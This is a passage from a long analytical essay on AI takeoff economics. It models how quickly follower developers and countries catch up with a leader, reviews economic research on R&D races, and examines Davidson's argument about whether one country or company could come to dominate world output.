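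Kokotajlo also expects spying to decline steeply once AI systems replace a developer's staff, because no employee would know the important secrets. He thinks a developer could keep its AI systems from leaking more easily than a whole industry of people. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline but doubts that they account for much of the spread of discoveries. He thinks rivals learned more from what OpenAI published and sold when it introduced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Followers might also rent the leader's AI and use it to copy technology developed elsewhere. The leader could forbid this but would lose sales.

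Rivals could retaliate by sharing their research with one another and withholding it from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If it succeeded, a leader that got 90% of its new ideas from public sources would lose most of its progress.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson has measurements of how much AI speeds up copying. Davidson's argument seems stronger for products that followers can examine with good AI of their own, and Kokotajlo's for methods that never leave the leader's data centres.

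### A follower that copies and invents

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader. The model resembles Nelson and Phelps's, with the follower's own research added. With A for the leader's capability, F for the follower's, a for the capability that the follower's own research adds each month and p for the catch-up rate, the follower advances by

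dF/dt = a + p · (A − F)

for as long as it is behind. If the leader advances by L units a month, the gap changes by L − a − p · (A − F) a month. It stops changing when that equals zero, which gives a resting gap of

A − F = (L − a)/p

Suppose the leader advances by 5 units a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 40 units, where diffusion adds 4 units a month and the follower also advances by 5. Diffusion would add more if the gap were wider and less if it were narrower, so the gap tends to return to 40. At 5 units a month, a 40-unit gap puts the follower eight months behind.

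If everyone's research becomes ten times faster but the catch-up rate stays at 10%, the resting gap grows to 400 units and the time lead is still eight months. If the catch-up rate also rises tenfold, the gap stays at 40 units and the time lead falls to 0.8 months. Kokotajlo's original assumption, that a lead could keep its length in months while progress sped up, would be correct for a follower that learns from the leader only through leaks that continue at their old pace, but it fails for one that gets most of its ideas from the same public sources as the leader.

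### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its time lead

Suppose the leader in this example stops at the resting gap of 40 units. The follower at first gains 5 units a month, 4 of them by copying, and at that rate it would draw level in eight months. But copying closes a fixed share of a shrinking gap, so it adds less every month. After eight months the follower is still 12.5 units behind and is gaining only 2.25 units a month. It catches up after about 16 months, twice the time lead, and covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. In general, catching up from a gap G takes

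ln(1 + pG/a)/p

months.

A follower that made all 5 units of monthly progress through its own research would catch up in eight months. Two followers equally far behind in time can therefore differ greatly in how soon they would overtake a leader that paused.

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. If it goes slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader completes the takeoff first. In the example, a leader that slows from 5 units a month to 2 stays ahead, but the gap shrinks towards 10 units. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 16.

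In a version of the model with accelerating research, Gan considers a leader that needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To match those two figures, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

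The 81% comes from a calibration that Gan calls illustrative, not from measurement, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version of the model, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, the share would be 94% for a four-month time lead and 58% for an eight-month one. The calibration shows how much copying the scenario's figures imply, but it is not evidence that any real follower copies that much.

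Gan's model also includes Kokotajlo's claim about leaks. Over the 18 months, the leader's pace rises about 28-fold, tenfold from better AI and the rest from more computing power, while the catch-up rate stays at 10.6%. Solving Gan's equations for a race in which nobody slows down puts the follower about 35% of the way through the takeoff when the leader finishes. The absolute gap grows elevenfold, from about 6% of the whole range to 65%, but the time lead shrinks from six months to about five. A ratio of their positions would be meaningless because zero on Gan's index only marks the start of the takeoff, and the follower begins below it.

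Better secrecy would give a leader somewhat more time to pause. In Gan's calibration, halving the catch-up rate raises the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months. Secrecy alone can't double the catch-up time, because the follower covers the last part of the gap mainly through its own research.

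### How much developers keep to themselves

It is difficult to measure how quickly secrets spread, but researchers can estimate how much developers differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of exam questions, to the computing power used to train it, its release date and its developer.

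Progress shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, but the differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used computing power 61 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it 2.3 times as efficiently. These advantages can come from better data, fine-tuning or engineering as well as from secret algorithms. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release date and developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

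At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to computing power. The top-scoring model at the end of the period they studied used roughly 5,000 times as much computing power as the one at the start. During those years, the methods that developers kept secret mostly helped them build good small models, and the overall lead depended mainly on who could afford the most chips. The data end before the recent speed-up in AI research, so the relative importance of computing power and secret methods may have changed since.

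Published ideas don't necessarily help every developer equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some algorithms save a larger proportion of computing power in larger training runs, so large developers gain more from them. If the leader has the largest training runs, publishing such algorithms would speed it up more than its rivals.

### When training becomes cheaper for everyone

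Developers can also catch up without learning the leader's secrets, because chips and publicly known methods keep improving. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They say falling costs have both an "access effect", which brings a given level of performance within reach of more people, and a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the same budget. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the large developer has reached more advanced capabilities.

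If two developers benefit equally from falling training costs and keep their budgets constant, faster cost reductions shorten the leader's time lead without changing the ratio of their effective compute. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on training and the follower $100 million, and the cost of any given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. The follower then reaches each level two years after the leader. If costs start to fall tenfold every six months, the time lead shrinks to six months, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

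Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to do better than that, because they raise their budgets faster. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Large developers also share less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. When developers don't publish their methods, the methods spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies and rivals who make the same discovery. A developer that releases a trained model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2, lets others skip the cost of training.

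The larger budget's lasting advantage also depends on whether performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task barely improves performance and followers can catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap eventually closes, even if the leader's effective compute grows at a permanently faster exponential rate. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

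The same two models can converge in error rate while diverging in the length of task they can complete. Suppose the leader's error rate on each step of a task halves every year, while that of a follower with a fixed budget halves every two years. A task fails if any step fails, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

| Year | Leader's error rate per step | Follower's error rate per step | Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Leader's task length divided by follower's |
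|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 8 | about 2 |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 6 | about 4 |
| 8 | 0.125% | 2% | 1.9 | about 16 |

The gap in accuracy first widens and then closes, while the ratio of task lengths keeps growing. The widening can last for years. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, compares the largest models with models trained on GPT-2's budget of $25,000 to $50,000. It estimates that the large models' advantage in predicting text peaks in the early to mid-2020s. Hoarding delays convergence because a follower benefits from fewer improvements. But Fogelson and colleagues find that on a measure with a ceiling, the gap still closes eventually unless shared progress stops completely.

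A ceiling helps a follower less when the follower competes directly with the leader. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where even a slightly faster system can take most of the profit.

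## Whether leaders or followers invest more in research races

The models so far take each racer's research effort as given. In practice, a leader can relax or press on, and a follower can try harder or give up. Economists have studied these choices since about 1980, mostly in models of two firms racing for a patent.

A race shows increasing dominance if the leader invests more than the follower, which tends to widen the gap. It shows action-reaction if the follower invests more, which tends to close the gap. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) defines the terms this way, though other economists use them differently. Even when the leader invests more, luck or copying can still close the gap.

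### What a discovery is worth to each side

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent would outspend its challengers because keeping a monopoly is worth more to it than a share of the market is worth to an entrant. Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns 10 a year. If an entrant patents a competing product, the two will earn 3 each. If the incumbent patents it first, it keeps its 10. The patent is therefore worth 7 a year to the incumbent and only 3 to the entrant. The incumbent would win even if its research cost twice as much, because matching an entrant willing to spend 3 would cost it 6, less than the 7 the patent is worth.

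Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this assumes nobody can sell a patent. An entrant with cheaper research could win the patent and sell it to the incumbent for anything between 3 and 7 a year. The monopoly would survive, but the incumbent would not have done the research.

Gilbert and Newbery treat the race as an auction that the higher bidder is certain to win. Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent may invest less than the challenger if nobody knows when the discovery will come. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so its own success would partly replace profit it already has.

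The speed of research affects whether the incumbent or the entrant gains more from an immediate discovery. At an interest rate of 10%, if the entrant would need 40 years on average, an immediate discovery is worth at least 24 in today's money to the entrant but only 14 to the incumbent, because the loss it would prevent for the incumbent is far off. If research is ten times faster, so that the entrant would need only four years on average, the discovery is worth 50 to the incumbent and at most 30 to the entrant.

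Speed helps the incumbent less if the new product makes the old one worthless. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year now, the winner will earn 12 a year and the loser nothing, and the discount rate is 10%. Each firm working alone would need 40 years on average to make the discovery. Ignoring research costs, making the discovery immediately rather than continuing the race is worth 33 to the incumbent and 100 to the challenger. If research is ten times as fast, the values are 53 and 70, so the challenger still has the stronger incentive, but by much less.

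### Races with several steps

Most research takes more than one discovery, and a firm can be ahead without having won. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can then decide the race. In their simplest model, two firms spend at the same fixed rate, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. Both would expect to lose money if neither dropped out. The leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even if its rival stayed in. Both firms can predict this, so the follower drops out immediately, although it might have won with some luck.

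A follower has a reason to compete if it can overtake the leader. It might do so by finishing the first stage of a two-stage project before the leader does, or because the leader learns of the follower's progress too late to respond. As the delay in learning of a rival's progress shrinks to zero, even a tiny head start becomes enough to deter the follower from competing.

In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added luck, and found that the follower stayed in the race but made less effort than the leader, and that efforts rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found both patterns in a two-stage race.

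The leader tries harder partly because it is closer to the prize. If the prize is worth 100, being one stage away might be worth 50 and being two stages away might be worth 20. A leader one stage away then gains 50 by completing its next stage, while a follower two stages away gains only 30. Firms try hardest when they are level, because whichever pulls ahead will probably win.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found more generally that the gap tends to move towards positions where the firms' joint payoff (their combined profits minus their research costs) is higher. With the figures above, a dominant firm earns 10 and two level firms earn 6 between them, so profits push the gap wider. If level firms earned 6 each, perhaps because their products suited different customers, profits would push the gap towards zero. Research costs can reverse the outcome.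 In some of the simulated races, the follower worked harder even though every other influence favoured the leader, because the pattern of effort and the movement of the gap reinforced each other.

A leader can also pull away when both firms spend the same. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), each firm has a fixed budget and chooses between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so a follower that wants to catch up has a reason to choose the other line, even if it is less promising. Suppose the better line succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. If the leader takes the better line and the follower takes the other, the leader gains a step on its rival 30% of the time and the follower gains one 20% of the time. The follower has a chance to catch up, but it is more likely to fall further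 behind. Cabral proves this for leaders that are well ahead and for lines of research that are almost equally promising. If one line is much better, both firms choose it.

### When the follower works harder

In most of these models, unfinished work on a stage doesn't improve a firm's chances of completing it. Doraszelski drops this assumption. In his model, a firm's rate of discovery is

h = λu + γz^ψ

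where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated, and λ and γ set how much each contributes. The exponent ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it builds up.

When ψ is 1, a knowledgeable firm has a good chance of winning even if it spends little, so it spends less than the follower, which can't rely on past work. Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half of them with ψ equal to 1. In that half, the follower outspent the leader in all but a few cases, which had numerical problems. Across the full set, the median race length was under five weeks in a tenth of the cases and over 30 years in another tenth. A faster race alone therefore doesn't ensure that the leader invests more.

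A follower can invest more than the leader and still be likely to lose. In one example, the follower starts with no knowledge and invests more throughout, but the leader still wins 72% of the time. When ψ is 2, so that knowledge becomes more useful as it accumulates, the follower often invests less at first and tries to catch up only once it has enough knowledge of its own. The follower invests more than the leader at every stage in only 13% of the cases where ψ is 2.

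Doraszelski calls the evidence sparse but thinks it favours action-reaction. He cites Lerner's study of disk-drive makers, in which firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate, and Khanna's study of high-end computers, in which firms that fell behind the frontier worked to catch up. Piazza and Zheng found that once American industry leaders have more than half the market or have led for ten years, their research effort falls as their advantage grows. They explain that leaders ease off because their rivals have given up, so a fall in a leader's effort doesn't necessarily show that anyone is catching up.

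Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Competition and Innovation* that fierce competition makes level rivals try harder but makes followers more likely to give up. In the earlier example, a dominant firm earns 10, level firms earn 3 each and a follower earns nothing. If a price war would cut the profits of level firms from 3 to 1, a level firm would gain 9 instead of 7 by pulling ahead, while a follower would gain only 1 instead of 3 by drawing level.

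Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation followed an inverted U, rising with competition until margins narrowed to about 5% of sales and then falling. They found a similar curve using reforms such as privatisation and the European single market, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation.

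The average technological gap between leaders and followers was also larger where competition was stronger, as the theory predicts. This is indirect evidence about research races, because the main results compare whole industries and don't show whether leaders outspent followers.

### How discounting links speed to investment

*Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) argues that lower interest rates raise the leader's investment in a race more than the follower's. Lower rates make the future profits from a lasting lead worth more today, so both firms have a reason to invest more. But both also know that they will compete harder if they draw level. The follower would have to go through that costly competition before it could lead, which discourages it from investing. The leader can avoid it by investing to move further ahead.

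Their simplest example has three possible gaps. Level firms earn 0.5 a year each. A firm that is one step ahead earns 1 and its rival nothing, and a lead of two steps is permanent. An effort of e costs e²/2 a year and produces e steps a year on average. Solving their equations for a leader that is one step ahead gives these results:

| Interest rate per year | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader wins permanently |
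|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.96 | 83% |
| 5% | 7.59 | 3.84 | 83% |

At a discount rate of 100%, the follower works harder than the leader, because another step would not raise the leader's current profit and distant profits count for little. At 5%, the leader works about twice as hard as the follower. The switch happens at about 50% here, but that threshold depends on the assumed cost of a step and isn't a forecast.

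Liu and colleagues write about interest rates, not about the speed of research, but it is possible to infer the effect of speed from their equations. Suppose research becomes k times as productive for both firms, so that an effort of e produces k · e steps a year at the same cost. Write r for the interest rate and v for the value of a firm. Leaving out the rival's moves, which scale in the same way, the equation for v is

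r · v = profit − e²/2 + k · e · (gain in v from a step)

Setting w = k · v turns this into

(r/k) · w = profit − e²/2 + e · (gain in w from a step)

In the model's equation, making research k times faster has exactly the same effect on each firm's effort as dividing the interest rate by k. At a 50% interest rate, a tenfold speed-up is therefore equivalent to a cut to 5%, and it raises the leader's chance of winning permanently from 75% to 83%. Faster research can't raise that chance much further in this example, because the leader's effort levels off at twice the follower's.

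In the full model, a lead can grow to any size but is never permanent. Each step multiplies productivity by the same factor, so a wider gap in steps means a higher capability ratio. As the interest rate approaches zero, the average gap grows without limit. Followers stop investing, and leaders invest only enough to offset diffusion.

In the full model, a speedup is equivalent to a lower interest rate only if diffusion speeds up as much as research does. If diffusion stays at its old pace, the leader benefits even more.

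The interest rate in the full model is the market rate minus the growth rate of profits. A takeoff would probably raise both. In the model, consumers' saving decisions make the market rate rise one for one with growth, so the difference stays the same. Faster research therefore reduces discounting per step.

A faster takeoff reduces discounting per step by less if it also makes a lead riskier. With an interest rate of 5% a year, one step a year, and a 10% chance each year that a new technology wipes out the lead, the leader discounts the value of its lead by about 15% per step. If steps and new technologies both come ten times as often, interest falls to 0.5% per step but the risk stays at 10%, for a total of about 10.5%. The speed-up would then add much less to the leader's incentive to invest than if the total had also fallen tenfold.

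A takeoff might also end before the gap has had time to grow. Liu and colleagues simulated a fall in the market interest rate from 4% to 2% and reported that growth fell below its original level within a year. *A Comment on: "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"* (Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido, 2023) corrects an error in the simulation's time scale and a second problem with the growth calculation. The corrections don't affect the theory, but with them the productivity boom lasts about 20 years and the gap grows much more slowly.

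The simulated interest rate, minus growth, falls by a factor of about two and a half. If research and diffusion instead became two and a half times faster, the 20 years would shrink to about eight, which is still far longer than a takeoff would last under many forecasts.

### When followers can jump

Liu and colleagues' result depends on followers having to catch up step by step. If every success by a follower put it in the lead, lower interest rates would always raise total investment. López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, who later found the time-scale error, tested a middle case in *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* (2021). In their model, a successful follower usually advances one step but sometimes catches up with the leader in a single jump. When they fitted the model to American data, they found that such jumps happen often enough for lower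 rates to increase both growth and competition.

Firms' strategic reactions to one another still slow growth in their model. If each firm responded only to the higher value of future profits, a fall of one percentage point in the rate at which households discount the future would raise annual growth by 0.15 points. Strategic reactions subtract 0.06 points from this, and changes in the mix of narrow and wide gaps add 0.01. By the same conversion from interest rates to speed, faster research would make markets in this model more competitive, provided that jumps also became proportionally more frequent.

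Secrecy could also give a follower that might otherwise give up more reason to continue when research speeds up. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower can overtake if the leader sees the follower's progress too late. If that progress stays hidden for three months, the leader could miss one step at today's pace and ten if research became ten times faster. This too is an inference, since their model doesn't include an acceleration.

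### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Several developers currently sell similar AI models, and the leader can change within weeks, so commercial AI is not winner-takes-all at present. Competition between near-equals probably lowers their combined profits, which pushes the gap wider in Budd and colleagues' model.

If the winner of a race for a decisive strategic advantage gets everything, each side has the same amount at stake, and the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's example loses its stronger motive to invest. A follower with no hope of overtaking might still drop out, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. It might also try to stop the leader through sabotage or a coalition, which none of these models includes.

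Jumps seem fairly common in AI today. Because developers mostly retrain from scratch, a follower with a good new method and enough chips doesn't have to reproduce every model the leader has built. This fits López-Salido and colleagues' model better than a model of a strictly step-by-step race. Jumps could become rarer once AI does most of the research, because the follower would be using weaker AI than the leader.

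AI research also differs from Doraszelski's main model in a way that favours the leader. In that model, accumulated knowledge adds to a firm's chance of success even if it stops spending, so the leader can invest less. In AI research, past progress mainly makes current spending more productive, because a better AI researcher still needs chips to run on and experiments to learn from. Doraszelski expects this would encourage the leader to invest more and move the race towards increasing dominance.

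Easy copying discourages research in these races, as it does in the models of economic growth. In Doraszelski's model, if the loser can copy a discovery immediately and for free, each firm prefers to wait for the other to pay for the research.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that governments can keep a second developer in the race more effectively by spreading technology than by using taxes or subsidies. At very low interest rates, taxing the leader's profits or subsidising the follower's research doesn't change the long-run growth rate in their model, but faster diffusion raises it. Their calibration implies that diffusion alone gives a follower one 21% improvement in productivity about every 25 years. AI developers copy each other much faster than that, so followers in AI have less reason to give up.

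Most of these models let firms spend as much as they find profitable. If a takeoff is too short to build data centres, neither side could invest much more, but both could still choose what to work on, as in Cabral's model. A follower would have to either copy the leader's approach and stay behind or gamble on a different one.

Cabral warns that the number of competitors matters, and compares the problem to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can protect its position by copying whatever the other does. If several boats are behind it on different courses, it can't copy them all. The leading AI developer has several rivals, so one of their gambles may succeed even if each is a poor bet.

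## Whether one country could grow to most of world output

If AI speeds up economic growth as well as research, the leading country's share of the world economy could rise too. Tom Davidson asks in an August 2025 article for Forethought whether it could rise to nearly 100%. A country that did this would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson leaves out military force, including its possible use by other countries to stop the leader, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

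He uses the hyperbolic formula given earlier, Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), with the same k for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. This requires the larger economy to improve its technology faster. If economies could only turn output into more labour, with machines building more of the same machines, large and small economies would grow at the same steady rate.

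Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/60, so that the larger economy's output would reach infinity at t = 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If one unit of time is 33 years, the economies start out growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years, at t = 0.9, they are growing at 30% and 5%.

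The time lead is always fixed under this formula. With these numbers, the larger economy follows 60/(1 − t) and the smaller one follows 60/(1.5 − t), which is the same curve half a unit (about 17 years) later. The larger economy reaches 100 at t = 0.4, and the smaller one does at t = 0.9.

Growth has to become very fast before one country produces almost everything. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which at 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If output began doubling every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival. He thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

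### Why the leader needs more than half

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. The relevant economies are therefore trading blocs, and a country outside the largest bloc falls behind however advanced it is. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries traded as one bloc and followed the same equation, American output would grow by 43% while the bloc's grew tenfold, and the American share would fall below 5%.

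A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could give one country that share. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, roughly as he says Britain's did between 1500 and 1900, the United States would have about 73% of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The United States could also form a bloc with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. By his figures, these six together already produce 50.5% of world output.

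A majority that small is useful only if output keeps growing by a very large factor. In Davidson's equation, a country that starts with 73% of world output reaches 90% once its own output has grown about fivefold. A country that starts with 60% has to grow 16-fold, and a bloc that starts with 50.5% has to grow about 400-fold. If growth slowed before then, the rest of the world would start to catch up.

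The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips, for example, takes specialised suppliers in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output and then stops trading, which cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of the total. He thinks it could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

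He adds that the loss might not last long. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months. The recovery is slower in his own equation, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. If the larger economy in the example stopped trading at t = 0.9 and fell from 600 to 200, it would need nearly seven years to return to 600. If it stopped trading at the start and fell from 60 to 20, it would need 67 years to recover. A leader that wanted to cut off the rest of the world would therefore do better to wait until growth was fast.

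Davidson's reply also assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the economy of 60 fell to a third of its size and the economy of 40 fell only to half, both would produce 20 and the first would lose its majority.

### How much the spread of technology matters

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology to other countries the most convincing objection. If American companies sell access to their AI, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Foreign buyers can also take apart chips and robots to learn how they work. An American company selling to a German one has no reason to charge for what the rest of the world learns from the sale. The American government would therefore have to block many of these sales because they would reduce the country's share of world output, even though they would make it richer.

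He also expects much of the new technology to appear outside the United States from the start. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, and AI is more valuable when it can direct them. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. American companies might still own much of the output or collect most of the profits.

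The 60-and-40 example can show how fast diffusion must be to prevent dominance. Suppose the smaller economy grows as before but also closes part of the gap by copying, as in Nelson and Phelps's model.

| Rate at which copying closes the gap | Larger economy's share at t = 0.9 | Share it tends towards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 86% | 100% |
| Half the larger economy's starting growth rate, with no later speed-up | 76% | 100% |
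| Always half the larger economy's current growth rate | 64% | 67% |
| Always equal to the larger economy's current growth rate | 55% | 50% |

A follower can prevent the leader's dominance if its copying speeds up along with growth, whereas copying at a constant pace only delays it. If the follower's catch-up rate stays at a fraction q of the leader's growth rate, the ratio of leader to follower settles at 1/q. To reach 90% of output, a leader growing at 90% a year would have to keep its rival from closing more than about 10% of the gap each year.

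Kokotajlo expects slower diffusion than Davidson does, but they agreed that followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy almost as fast as the leader invents. Davidson estimates that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, being six months behind would mean about a millionfold difference in effective compute. He compares the leader's advantage to having a thousand times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. He accepts that German companies using the weaker AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expects the burst of software progress to end, after which Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, Germany would still have time to catch up.

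Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial booms to overlap. He thinks the leader could own more than half of the industrial capacity that mattered for further growth by the time rivals had comparable AI. He believes even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if there were no war or embargo. He concedes the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power, so he assumes in his example that the lead lasts six months. The disagreement depends largely on whether factories and robots could double in number within weeks or a few months, and there is no direct evidence on that.

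Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably grow to most of world output, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also make such an effort.

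### Whether a bloc would hold together

If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson raises this objection and replies that some groups would take the risk, and that AI might help countries make promises they couldn't break. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology might unite the members against outsiders without giving any of them a reason to split again, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

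The reply about government doesn't apply to a bloc, and only blocs produce more than half of world output today. A single country has a government but would first need AI to raise its share above half.

### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it almost all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. Then, before a rival developed comparable AI, it would need to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined.

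He estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is enough. But Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work is a doubling time of about a year. At that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

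He later decided that the nine months should start after the burst of software progress, when the company would have much better AI for designing robots. This made him less sceptical, though he would still bet against the company succeeding. He then described a more plausible case, in which the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital that doubles in a month at first and then faster. Doubling only once a month would give it $16 trillion after six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double about every 17 days on average.

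The company would also have to share its gains with the businesses it depends on. ASML could refuse to sell to it for six months and then deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo thinks the company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replies that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient builder would need many months to replace them, which is longer than the lead in his example.

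A company has one advantage over a country in that it can more easily refuse sales that would spread its technology. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, since industrial power on that scale could become military power.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Once the leader reaches the limits of growth, followers can catch up in technology, and the leader's share of output falls again. Davidson suggests that the leader could keep its share by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

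Suppose two countries have equal resources on Earth, but better technology lets one produce 90% of their combined output. If the other catches up in technology, each will produce half. But if they divide the solar system's resources in proportion to output before then, the leader will keep about 90% of output even after the technology gap closes, so in this case dividing space preserves the lead without increasing it.

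Davidson leaves open whether the leader could claim more than its share of output. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter expects that the first actor to surround the sun with solar collectors would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The formula for a fixed time lead suggests how this could happen. Suppose both countries start with the same equipment, double it every six months and keep whatever they reach first. A country that starts one year ahead ends up with 80% of the solar system, and one that starts five years ahead with 99.9%. With faster doubling, the same head start yields a larger share. The calculation assumes that the follower can't stop the leader or claim anything by treaty.

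### When the rest of the world adopts AI late

In ChatGDP's model, described earlier and also published in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a large gap opens without such explosive growth. Growth in the leading economies, including China, levels off at 18% a year, and a ten-year delay leaves poorer countries with about a fifth of the income they would have had without it.

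The delay comes mainly from costs. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000 and the employer would lose $48,000. Employers there will wait until robots are much cheaper.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the model, shows that when machine costs fall faster, the takeoff and the delay shorten by the same proportion. The table applies this to the central case, with final growth still at 18%.

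| Time for machine costs to halve | Length of takeoff | Adoption delay | Final income compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 30 years | 20 years | 4% |
| 3 years (central case) | 15 years | 10 years | 20% |
| 18 months | 7.5 years | 5 years | 45% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 3.3 years | 59% |

A faster takeoff therefore leaves poorer countries less far behind, as long as it is faster because of falling machine costs and the final growth rate stays the same. If the delay halved and the boost to growth doubled, from 16 percentage points to 32, the final figure would again be 20%, because speeding up everything equally leaves the relative lead unchanged, as shown earlier.

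A takeoff can also be short because most tasks are about equally hard to automate. In that case, the delay stays at ten years and the final figure stays at 20%.

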